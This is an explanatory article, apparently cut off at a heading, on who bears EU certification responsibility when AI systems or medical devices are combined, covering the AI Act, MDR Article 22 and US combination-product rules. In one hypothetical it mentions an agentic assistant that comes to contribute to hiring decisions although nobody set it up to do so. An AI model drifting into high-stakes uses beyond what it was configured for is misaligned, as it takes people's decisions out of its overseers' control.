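# Who bears certification responsibility when AI systems are assembled from certified parts

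## How products are certified, and what counts as a certified part in AI

Certification responsibility is the legal duty to show that a product meets the requirements that apply to it, and to answer for the product if it does not. In the European Union, this duty normally falls on one company per product. This works well for a product like a kettle, but less well for one assembled from several makers' parts, because checking each part does not show that the whole product meets the requirements. Medical device regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in surgical kits, connected monitors and prefilled injection pens. AI developers now face it too, since few of them build a whole product themselves. For example, one company may train a language model, another may build a tool around it, and a customer may connect the tool to its own records.

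The main law for AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act takes most of its procedure from older European product law, which also includes the medical device regulations. The procedure is easiest to follow with one product from one maker.

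### From the requirements to the CE mark

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Suppose a company wants to sell software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation.

The company first states the intended purpose, the use for which it specifies and assesses the product. This purpose determines which laws apply and how strict they are. Here it makes the software a medical device and very probably a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's term for a system that must undergo conformity assessment because of its intended use or the product it belongs to. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the requirements for such systems, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

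The company next writes a technical file describing how the software works, what data it used, which risks the company found and what its tests showed, in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the product complies. Someone then checks the file and the company's way of working against the requirements. Who does the checking varies, and it matters a good deal. If the product passes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product or its papers, and enters the product in a public database where the law requires that. The company may sell the product only after these steps. activeMind.legal's *Article 16*, a reprint of the AI Act's list of provider duties, follows the same order and ends with the company's duty after the sale to correct a product that turns out not to comply. The company must also monitor how the product performs in use.

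The CE mark is the maker's own claim that it has done all of the above, and the maker is responsible for that claim. No government has examined the product, though buyers often take the mark for a government seal of approval.

One of the two ways to check a product is internal control, in which the maker checks itself. Under the AI Act's procedure, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reprints, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical file against the requirements, and verifies that the system's design and development process matches the file. No outsider has to read the file unless an authority asks for it.

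The other way uses a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the maker's quality system and continues to inspect it, and separately examines the product's technical file. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate. The maker still signs the declaration and carries the responsibility.

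The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of the AI Act's Annex III, which cover most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including education, employment and credit scoring. Biometric systems (point 1) need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI that belongs to a product covered by older safety law follows that law's procedure, which usually requires a notified body for medical devices that pose any real risk.

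So "certified" covers two rather different things. A surgical risk score will normally have had an outside examiner; a CV-ranking tool will have had its own maker's word. Both are certified parts in the sense that matters for assembly, since each has passed the assessment its own law requires, and an assembler who looks only for the CE mark could miss the difference. (A notified body's number beside the mark gives it away.)

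### What a certificate covers

A certificate or declaration covers the product as the technical file describes it, used for its intended purpose. Schnurr gives an example of how narrow this coverage can be. A retailer buys an AI system that has passed its assessment for one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data that the vendor never trained or validated it on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates.

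The software still carries its CE mark, but the assessment behind it barely relates to what the software now does. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment under the Act. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

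Smaller departures are harder to classify. Schnurr's variants include extending the tool to every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, and changing the scoring weights through a settings page the vendor supplies. The last change leaves the code and training data untouched but may still alter the risk to applicants. Whether the certificate covers such changes depends largely on how the vendor defined its scope at the start. The vendor can pay more for a broad assessment or choose a narrow one that leaves more of the re-assessment to its customers.

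The same logic applies to connections with other products. The AI Act's list of contents for the technical file includes a description of how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems, where applicable. But each maker describes only its own product. The maker of a risk score can describe the score's output format and meaning, but it can't vouch for what another company's software does with the score, and its certificate doesn't cover that either.

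### Which AI parts can carry a certificate

An AI product may contain several things that look as if somebody has approved them. Only some have been through conformity assessment.

| Part | Who assesses it before sale | What the assessment covers | CE mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system for hiring, education, credit and similar uses | Its provider | The system, for its intended purpose | Yes |
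| High-risk biometric AI system | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards | The system, for its intended purpose | Yes |
| High-risk AI system that is, or belongs to, a medical device | Normally a notified body, under device law | The device, including its AI | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| General-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant | Nobody, unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose | Nothing | No |
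| Organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private certification body | How the organisation manages AI | No |

The general-purpose model, such as a large language model that others build into their own systems, causes the most trouble. Under the AI Act, its maker (the model provider) must chiefly document the model and inform the companies that build on it. The provider does not have to put the model through a conformity assessment, and there is no CE mark for a model. A provider can sign the EU's code of practice and use it to show that it meets its duties, but the code does not have the legal force of a harmonised standard. The recitals to the EU's 2026 amendments state that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

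A chat assistant built on such a model is in much the same position. Schnurr points out that because it has no single intended purpose, it has no initial assessment, so there is no baseline against which to judge later changes. An assembler therefore cannot even check whether a new use falls within the original assessment, as they could with a certified part.

ISO/IEC 42001 causes a different kind of confusion. This international standard, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how management reviews the results. Auditors certify the organisation, so the certificate is not evidence that any particular model is accurate or that any particular product is safe. European product law also separates an organisation's management from its products, which is why a notified body under the AI Act must examine both the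 quality system and the technical file. If a supplier offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its component is compliant, the certificate roughly corresponds to the quality system part of that examination, but is based on different criteria.

### Roles in device law and in the AI Act

Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for certification. The manufacturer is the company that makes a device, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. The AI Act's counterpart is the provider, which develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Both definitions depend more on whose name is on the product than on who did the work, so a company can be a provider without having written any of the code. Where the AI is itself a medical device, the manufacturer and provider will usually be the same company.

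Importers and distributors must check that the mark and the papers are in order, but they don't have to carry out their own assessment. Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as the retailer or a hospital. Deployers have duties about use and oversight but none about certification. However, they can take on the duties of a provider without noticing. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

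Neither law defines a role called "integrator". The AI Act's closest term is "downstream provider", a provider whose system integrates an AI model, but this doesn't describe someone who joins four finished systems into a fifth. Device law, unlike the AI Act, has a special position for companies that combine devices into a system or procedure pack, meaning devices that belong together for a specific medical purpose.

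### The law in December 2026

Almost none of the AI Act's certification rules apply yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

The standards turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a company can test. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023,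 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The only harmonised standard that exists covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, so it too applies to the company rather than the product. Providers still have no harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust enough, and assemblers have no common measure for comparing two certified components.

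Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A hospital that connects AI systems in 2029 could therefore be joining parts that have passed an AI Act assessment to parts that lawfully never had one.

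It is also uncertain whether most of the AI Act will apply to medical devices at all. Annex I of the Act lists related product laws in two sections. Device law is in Section A, which means the Act's requirements apply directly to devices and the assessment under device law must include those requirements. As things stand, then, the maker of an AI device will go through a single assessment under the device procedure from August 2028. Notified bodies for devices can assess the AI requirements if their existing designation covers their competence to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties can be dropped where a sector's own law protects people equally well.

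Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI in products listed in Section B, and the other requirements have to come from the sector's law. The July amendments moved machinery to Section B and obliged the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law. They did not move medical devices, although the Commission had already proposed doing so in a bill of 16 December 2025. The bill's main purpose, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025), is to reduce the regulatory burden on device manufacturers. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an evaluation of the current rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to Trevino's September 2026 trade column, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the bill would also relax the risk classes of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification.

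The bill is not law. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's text, with some changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote in December. Parliament and Council must then agree on one text. In a press release of 30 September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's inspection companies, warned of a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act. Its members earn money from assessments, so it has an interest, but the description seems fair. Article 25, the AI Act's rule on who becomes a provider along the supply chain, is not among the few articles that apply under Section B. If devices move there, device law alone will again determine who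 answers for a combination of AI devices.

### Two examples

The following two cases come from Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The cases are invented, but nothing in them is unusual.

A large hospital uses a chain of four AI systems, each from a different vendor, in the care of surgical patients. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself.

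- System A estimates, before the operation, the risk of death within 30 days and of major complications.
- System B sits in the anaesthesia workstation, watches vital signs and suggests doses. It treats a patient more cautiously if System A has rated the patient high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alert when they deteriorate. It also uses System A's rating: high-risk patients get tighter alarm thresholds, and low-risk patients get looser ones so that staff don't drown in alarms.
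- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from the probability of deterioration that System C calculates.

The hospital's clinical information system passes the results along. System A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The vendor had announced this kind of update in its change plan, so the update probably needs no new assessment. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, and Systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them, so System C can perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

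Schnurr treats all four systems as high-risk. This is slightly debatable for System D, because the amended Act no longer counts AI that serves only efficiency or convenience as a safety component. But the Act still counts such AI if its failure would endanger health, and sending a deteriorating patient home would seem to be such a failure.

The recruiting tool is built on a chat assistant that runs on a general-purpose model. A company licenses the assistant and writes software that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, so the finished tool needs a conformity assessment, but the assistant never had one.

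Schnurr adds two less clear cases. In one, the company gives the assistant to all its staff, and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank them by hand. In the other, the assistant has gained the ability to plan and use tools, and it contributes to hiring decisions though nobody set it up to do so.

The two cases are nearly opposites. Every part of the hospital chain has passed an assessment, but no one has assessed the whole chain. The recruiting tool has an obvious maker, but its most important part has no certificate.

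There are four possible answers to who is responsible for the whole system in cases like these. The assembler may count as the manufacturer of a new product and owe a full assessment of it. The assembler may vouch only that the parts are compatible and correctly joined, while each maker remains responsible for its own part. The makers of the parts may share the duty, since they know best how their parts behave. Or the duty may rest with whoever connects the parts when putting them to use, even if, like the hospital, that party has never sold a product.

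## First view: the assembler answers for the whole as its manufacturer

On this view, anyone who assembles certified parts into a working system has made a new product and must provide the same proof of compliance as any other manufacturer. The assembler can include the parts' certificates in the technical file as evidence, but must still show that the whole system complies.

The first argument for this view is that every conformity assessment measures a product against its intended purpose, and a combination usually has a purpose that none of its parts had. The company behind the recruiting tool, not the maker of the chat assistant, decided that the assistant should shortlist shop staff. The company also chose this assistant over its rivals, wrote the prompt and decided what the customer sees on the screen. Only the company made those choices, so only it can explain in a technical file why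 they are safe. The assembler is also usually the only party that has all the parts and can test them together.

Having a single manufacturer also makes someone responsible for failures that arise where two products meet. If each maker answers only for its own product, nobody may be responsible for such a failure, since both makers can truthfully show that their product did what its file describes. With one manufacturer, a regulator or an injured patient knows whom to contact, and the companies can dispute who pays among themselves afterwards. Suppliers also benefit, because they don't have to foresee every product that someone might build around their part.

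This is already the rule for ordinary goods. A kettle maker that buys its thermostats from a supplier is still responsible for the whole kettle. The Commission's handbook on EU product law, the *Blue Guide* (2022), extends the principle to combinations of products: whoever assembles a finished product must choose suitable parts, and CE marks on the parts do not guarantee that the result complies. However, a combination of compliant parts does not always count as a finished product that must comply as a whole, and the *Blue Guide* leaves that decision to the manufacturer, case by case. This creates a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer would have to pay for the assessment. Device law and the AI Act both limit that discretion.

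### When a pack of devices becomes a device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, does not make every assembler a manufacturer. A company that combines CE-marked devices within the limits their makers set can take a lighter route, under Article 22(1) to (3), and vouch only for the combination. Article 22(4) closes that route in three situations:

- The system or pack contains a device without a CE mark.
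- The chosen devices are not compatible in view of their original intended purposes.
- The company sterilised the pack in a way that departs from the manufacturer's instructions.

Suppose a company sells a kit for knee operations, with drapes, clamps, a drill and a disposable cutting guide, all of them CE-marked. If it swaps the cutting guide for a cheaper one with no mark, the whole kit becomes "a device in its own right". The company then owes the full assessment that any device manufacturer owes, including a clinical evaluation of the kit and, in all but the lowest-risk cases, a notified body. The same would happen if the drill's maker had specified it only for small bones, or if the company sterilised the kit with radiation when the instructions for the drapes call for gas. (In practice the cheapest remedy is often to put the certified guide back.)

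In all of these situations, the makers' own assessments no longer cover the contents of the assembled product, so the assembler has to produce its own proof. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. If the AI Act contained a copy of Article 22(4), any high-risk tool built on a general-purpose model or chat assistant would be a product in its own right, and its integrator would be a manufacturer, because those models and assistants have no CE mark.

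An integrator could object that device law also lets a pack contain ordinary goods that comply with their own legislation, provided they have a proper place in the medical procedure. By that analogy, a model whose provider has met the AI Act's documentation duties would be more like ordinary scissors than an unmarked drill. The analogy seems weak when the model itself does the ranking.

### One application for a drug and its device

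US law applies the first view more fully to combination products, which join a drug, device or biological product with another of these types. In a prefilled injection pen, for example, the medicine and the pen are the constituent parts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centres for drugs, biological products and devices, each with its own rules, so it needs a way to decide which centre reviews a combination product.

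Under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 3 (21 CFR Part 3), the lead centre depends on the combination's primary mode of action, which is the one expected to contribute most to its overall intended therapeutic effect. In an injection pen this is normally the medicine, so if the medicine is a drug, the drug centre leads and consults the device centre. In a drug-coated stent, the stent holds an artery open and the coating helps stop it from narrowing again. Holding the artery open is the primary mode of action, so the device centre leads.

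When nobody can identify the primary mode of action with reasonable certainty, the FDA assigns the product to the centre that already handles combinations with similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If there is no such centre, the product goes to the one with the most expertise in its most significant safety and effectiveness questions. A company that is unsure about the assignment can file a request of up to 15 pages with its own recommendation. If the FDA does not answer within 60 days of filing, the recommendation stands.

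The lead centre then reviews the product as a whole, normally under one application from one company. Earlier clearance of the syringe for general use may shorten the file, but it does not show whether this medicine stays stable in that syringe for two years, or whether patients with arthritic hands can inject the full dose.

Subpart A of 21 CFR Part 4 does something similar for manufacturing. Drug factories and device factories work under different quality rules, and a prefilled pen is subject to both. The company may follow both sets in full, or follow one and add specified parts of the other. A drug company would add the device rules on management responsibility, design controls, purchasing and corrective action, plus installation and servicing where they apply. A device company would add drug rules such as those on stability testing, expiry dates and reserve samples. A plant that makes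 only the syringe can keep to the device rules, and the combined system can start at the site where the drug and device come together.

Design controls are probably the most important addition for a drug company. They require the company to show that the finished pen meets its users' needs, which is different from showing that every batch of medicine and every syringe meets its specification.

This shows that one company can answer for a product made largely of other companies' parts. But FDA reviewers read the pen maker's file before the pen goes on sale, whereas the maker of a hiring tool checks its own file under the AI Act's internal control procedure. The American experience is therefore weaker support for making one company responsible when that company also checks its own compliance.

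### How Article 25 makes someone a provider

Most integrators are already providers under the AI Act's basic definition. Article 25 catches companies that start from somebody else's finished system.

Under Article 25(1)(a), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market or in service by putting its name or trademark on it, even if it changes none of the code. For example, a payroll firm that resells a vendor's CV-ranking tool under its own brand becomes the tool's provider. The rule is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, but it is unclear whether a contract can move the legal duty itself or only decide who does the work and pays for it. The first view requires that a contract cannot move the duty, because otherwise a regulator would have to read a private contract to find out who is responsible.

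Article 25(1)(b) covers a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The rule applies to one system at a time, which matters for assembly. Adding video analysis to an assessed CV tool changes that tool, but feeding the tool's output into another vendor's assessed system may change neither product.

Article 25(1)(c) is the rule that best fits an integrator. It applies to a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, even if the system is a general-purpose one. If the system was already high-risk for another purpose, the rule does not apply, and the change matters only if it counts as a substantial modification.

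In all of these cases the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, though it generally must still help the new provider. So under the Act the role passes from one company to another, much as it would under the first view.

Article 25(3) deals with AI that is a safety component of a product under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which still include device law. The product's manufacturer becomes the provider of the AI if the AI goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later. For example, a company that makes patient monitors and buys alarm-prediction software from a specialist becomes the provider of that software, even if the software arrives as an update two years after the monitor. The European Commission adds in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification that such a component belongs in the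 product's overall safety assessment even if the specialist also sells it separately.

This is the first view in almost pure form, though the rule no longer covers machinery and may lose medical devices too.

None of these rules refers to combining systems. A company that connects several high-risk systems without changing their names, code or stated purposes has arguably done nothing on the list.

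### Several AI systems treated as one

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, partly fill this gap. The relevant passage is mainly about stopping companies from avoiding high-risk status by splitting a system into parts.

The temptation comes from Article 6(3) of the Act, which exempts a system that serves an Annex III use if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Suppose the recruiting company splits its tool into three modules. The first turns CVs into a table of qualifications, the second compares the table with the job description, and the third sorts the results. Turning unstructured data into structured data is one of the Act's own examples of a narrow procedural task, so the first module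 would seem to be exempt, and the company might try to make a similar argument for the other two.

Under the draft, several AI systems count as a single system for classification if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Exemptions for individual modules then no longer apply, so the split achieves nothing. The same rule applies to agentic systems, in which AI programs plan and carry out linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

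Under the draft, however, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A function that runs independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose is outside the high-risk rules. The module that extracts qualifications cannot be separated in this way, because the ranking depends on its table. A program that books interview rooms presumably could be. The status of a duplicate detector may depend on what it does. Marking two identical applications is harmless enough, but deleting one before the ranking could decide somebody's case.

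Lawyers have mostly read the passage the same way. Freshfields describes the carve-out as limited, and Arthur Cox lists the whole-system approach among its key points for businesses. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called the approach "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agentic systems.

The software industry is much less happy with the draft guidelines. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a position paper from a software trade association, argues that the draft could turn the developer of a low-risk component into a high-risk provider because of what another company later does with it. BSA wants the Commission to rely on Article 25 instead, with a "single, identifiable and accountable provider" for each high-risk system. This support for the first view is unsurprising, because many software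 companies supply components and the view would relieve them of a burden.

The text of the draft still gives BSA's objection some support. One paragraph classifies the combined system, but a later one applies the label to the component, which "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a system. Read literally, the later paragraph does not require components of agentic systems to influence a decision. It also refers the reader to the wrong paragraph, one about natural persons, so perhaps its exact wording should not be given much weight. Elsewhere the Commission writes that a system's classification depends on the purpose its own provider gives it, and that the provider must assess this before the system goes on the market. On that principle, if a developer sells a general document parser and never offers it for hiring, a customer who later decides to use it for hiring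 should become the high-risk provider, not the developer.

The draft never identifies the provider of the combined system. Treating the pieces as one system suggests that it has one provider, most naturally the company that configured them, but the draft is about classification and leaves the allocation of duties to other guidance. The European Commission says in a footnote that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows it is required to write.

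Neither document has appeared in final form. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported in July that the consultation on the classification draft had closed and that business groups were complaining of legal uncertainty. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a new draft template for fundamental rights assessments among the Commission's latest steps, but reports no final guidelines on classification or on Article 25. Even the final versions will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

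### The recruiting tool and the hospital chain

The recruiting tool is the easy case because the company developed a system for ranking candidates and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider and is responsible for the assessment. Even if the product were just the chat assistant with a long prompt, Article 25(1)(c) would still make the company the provider, because it gave the assistant a high-risk purpose.

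According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft answer, an assistant is high-risk if its provider describes it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Article 25(1)(c) would then not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The recruiting company would still be the provider of its own tool under the basic definition, but the assistant would also need an assessment.

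BSA objects that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. This somewhat overstates the draft, which requires providers to set clear and consistent limits in their terms, instructions and marketing.

Schnurr's two less clear variants are harder for the first view. In one, HR staff use a general assistant to compare candidates. Ranking the candidates by hand doesn't help much, because under the draft human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and a specific evaluation of a candidate is more than preparation. But it is hard to say that the employer "modified the intended purpose" of the assistant when a few people in one department started using it that way. In the other variant, an agentic assistant gradually becomes involved in hiring decisions. The draft's rule for agentic systems fits this case poorly, because it requires an intended high-risk purpose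 and nobody intended one. This variant may therefore lack what the first view requires, an assembler who made a choice.

The European Commission's rule about combined systems is in the part of the draft on Annex III, but the four systems in the hospital chain are medical devices and come under Annex I. For Annex I, the Commission treats an AI system as a product in itself if it is independently on the market, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the listed product laws. All four systems meet these conditions, so they are four products, and nothing in the passage makes the combination a fifth. Article 22(4) of the MDR doesn't do so either, because Article 22 covers combinations that someone places on the market, and the hospital isn't selling anything.

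The answer changes if a company buys the four systems and sells them to hospitals as a single package for surgical care. All four carry the CE mark, so the seller's duties depend on whether they are compatible. Suppose the maker of System C, the ward monitor, validated it with risk grades that doctors enter by hand, and its instructions allow no other source. A package that feeds it System A's automated scores would then go beyond System C's original intended purpose, and the seller would have to have the whole package fully assessed as a device.

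As manufacturer of the whole chain, the assembler would have to study, for example, what happens when System A wrongly rates a patient as low-risk. System C then loosens the alarm thresholds for a patient who needs tight ones, and System D may free the bed because System C has raised no alarm. None of the four makers has any obvious reason to run that test on the whole chain.

The first view implies that the hospital should run it too, because the hospital chose the four systems and decided they would read each other's outputs. Current law does not clearly require this.

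### Can a small integrator vouch for a model it cannot inspect?

The company behind the recruiting tool might have only twelve employees, no access to the underlying model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or training data, and little knowledge of how the model's developer dealt with bias. It would still have to sign a declaration that the finished tool meets requirements on data governance, accuracy and robustness. The worry is that it will rely on the supplier's marketing when it signs, leaving sole responsibility with a company that doesn't know what it has vouched for.

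Part of this worry is exaggerated, because a company can test a lot from the outside, just as the maker of an injection pen can test the pen without knowing how to make glass. The company can run the tool on a large set of CVs that experienced recruiters have already graded. It can also change the names, or rephrase the same work history in five ways, and see whether the rankings change.

Training data is a more serious difficulty, since outside testing cannot fully reveal what a model learned from. Article 10(6) of the AI Act limits the data requirements to test data when a company develops a system without techniques that involve training a model. The Act does not say whether writing prompts around somebody else's trained model qualifies. The objection is much weaker if it does, but otherwise the integrator needs information that only the model provider has.

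A defender of the first view would reply that the integrator can choose another supplier. Device makers routinely have to do this, because their quality rules require them to evaluate suppliers and check what they buy, and a supplier that reveals too little loses the order. This reply is weaker for AI. An integrator can pick a model with downloadable weights, freeze it at one version and test it for as long as it likes, but it can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on. A twelve-person company also has little bargaining power with a large model provider.

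The draft guidelines could also reduce the choice of suppliers, because they give the provider of a general-purpose assistant a reason to rule out high-risk uses in all its materials, so that the assistant does not count as high-risk. Under the amended Article 25(2), a provider that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one also has no duty to help a company that does so anyway. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they reward suppliers for refusing customers that want to build high-risk systems.

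In the United States, a drug supplier that doesn't want to show its formula to a customer can place it in a confidential master file at the FDA and authorise the customer's application to refer to it. The FDA's reviewer can then read the formula even though the customer can't. The customer still answers for the whole product, as the first view requires. The AI Act has no equivalent, and a hiring tool assessed under internal control would have no outside reviewer to read such a file.

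Narrowing the tool's purpose is a better reply. A small company can hardly test a tool that ranks applicants for any job in any language. It can test one that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs in one country against a fixed competency profile, because it can build a test set that covers most of the cases the tool will handle. But the draft requires these limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials, so the company can't certify the tool for shop staff and advertise it for every vacancy.

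The assembler also cannot easily avoid the high-risk rules by narrowing the system's role. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, and Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their performance or reliability. Ranking candidates nearly always involves profiling.

Some integrators won't be able to produce convincing evidence even for a narrow purpose. On the first view, they should not sell the tool. This seems right for a CV ranker, because employers can keep reading CVs themselves and a declaration that nobody can back up would not protect applicants.

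## Second view: the assembler vouches only for the combination

On this view, a company that assembles certified parts is responsible only for how it combines them. It checks that the parts are compatible, follows their makers' instructions and signs a statement that it has done so.

The case for this view is strongest when the assembler adds very little. For example, a company might pack gloves, forceps, scissors and sutures into one sterile pouch for closing wounds. Each item has already passed the assessment required by the law that covers it. If the company had to assess the pouch as a new device, it would need evidence that the sutures hold and the gloves don't tear. The makers already have that evidence, so the company would have to persuade them to share it or repeat their tests. The pouch would cost more, and nobody would learn anything new about the sutures.

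A signature is also worth more when the signer knows the statement is true. The packing company knows what went into the pouch, what the instructions allow and whether the seal held, but not how strong the sutures are after ten days in a patient. A twelve-person company that signs for a language model it can't inspect has the same problem on a larger scale, and the second view would let it sign only for the combination.

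### What the assembler declares under Article 22

European medical device law has had a route like this for decades. Johner Institute's *Systems and procedure packs* traces it to Article 12 of the old Medical Device Directive, which required a declaration of mutual compatibility. The route is now in Article 22 of the MDR, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017).

The route covers procedure packs and systems. A procedure pack, such as a first aid kit, is a combination of products that a company packages together and sells for a specific medical purpose. A system, such as an X-ray system, is a combination of products, packaged together or not, that are meant to be connected or combined for a specific medical purpose. Both examples come from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on UDI for systems and procedure packs* (2020), which representatives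 of all the member states endorsed. AI devices that pass data to each other would be a system.

Under Article 22(1), the assembler may combine CE-marked devices with other CE-marked devices, with CE-marked diagnostic tests, or with other products that comply with their own legislation and have a good reason to be there. The combination must suit the intended purpose of each item and stay within the limits of use that its maker set. Under Article 22(2), the assembler then declares three things:

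- It verified that the items are compatible with each other, in accordance with the makers' instructions, and followed those instructions in its own work.
- It packaged the product and gave users the relevant information, including the makers' own.
- It applied appropriate methods of internal monitoring, verification and validation to the activity of combining the items.

It is unclear how much the last of these requires. For a pouch of gloves and scissors, it presumably means checking that the right items go in and that the seal holds. For connected devices, it could mean testing whether they still work properly when connected, which is much more work. Article 22 does not specify the methods, and in most cases no outsider checks the assembler's choice.

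An assembler that sterilises the product is an exception and must involve a notified body. Under Article 22(3), however, that body assesses only what keeps the product sterile until the packaging is opened or damaged. It could therefore approve the sterilisation of a pack whose contents don't work together.

The finished pack gets no CE mark of its own. This is consistent, since a second mark would imply an assessment of the whole pack that nobody has made. A buyer who sees a mark on every item may well assume that somebody has made one. The pack must show the assembler's name and address and come with the usual labelling and instructions. The assembler must keep its statement for as long as the makers must keep their own documents, which is at least 10 years after the last device was sold, or 15 years for implants. If the periods differ, the longest applies.

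The assembler must also register itself and the pack in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and give the pack its own unique device identifier (UDI), a code for tracing devices. Company registration became compulsory for pack producers as well as manufacturers on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, a notice from the Irish regulator HPRA.

One part of the coding system would work badly for AI. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, packs with the same group of components and the same intended purpose share a basic identifier, even if the components come from different makers. Scissors from different makers are much alike, but two surgical risk scores with the same purpose can rate the same patient differently.

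Article 22 does not cover some suppliers of several devices. If a customer orders sterile tweezers, a needle and gloves, and the supplier ships them in one box without intending them to be used together, the supplier is only a distributor. In 2020 the group added a second example, surgical sets that arrive in trays for the hospital to restock and sterilise. An AI consultancy could similarly argue that it merely delivered four products the hospital had asked for. That argument would be weaker if the consultancy also wrote the software that connects them.

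The pending revision of device law would barely change any of this. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) keeps the three declarations and adds that the statement must identify the items in the pack and any notified body involved in sterilisation. It's slightly surprising that Article 22(2) doesn't already require a list of contents. The proposal would also name assemblers in the article on registering companies and let authorities charge them fees, but it leaves the conditions for using the route unchanged. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* on the proposal, the UK Government expects the EU to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027.

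### Convenience kits in the United States

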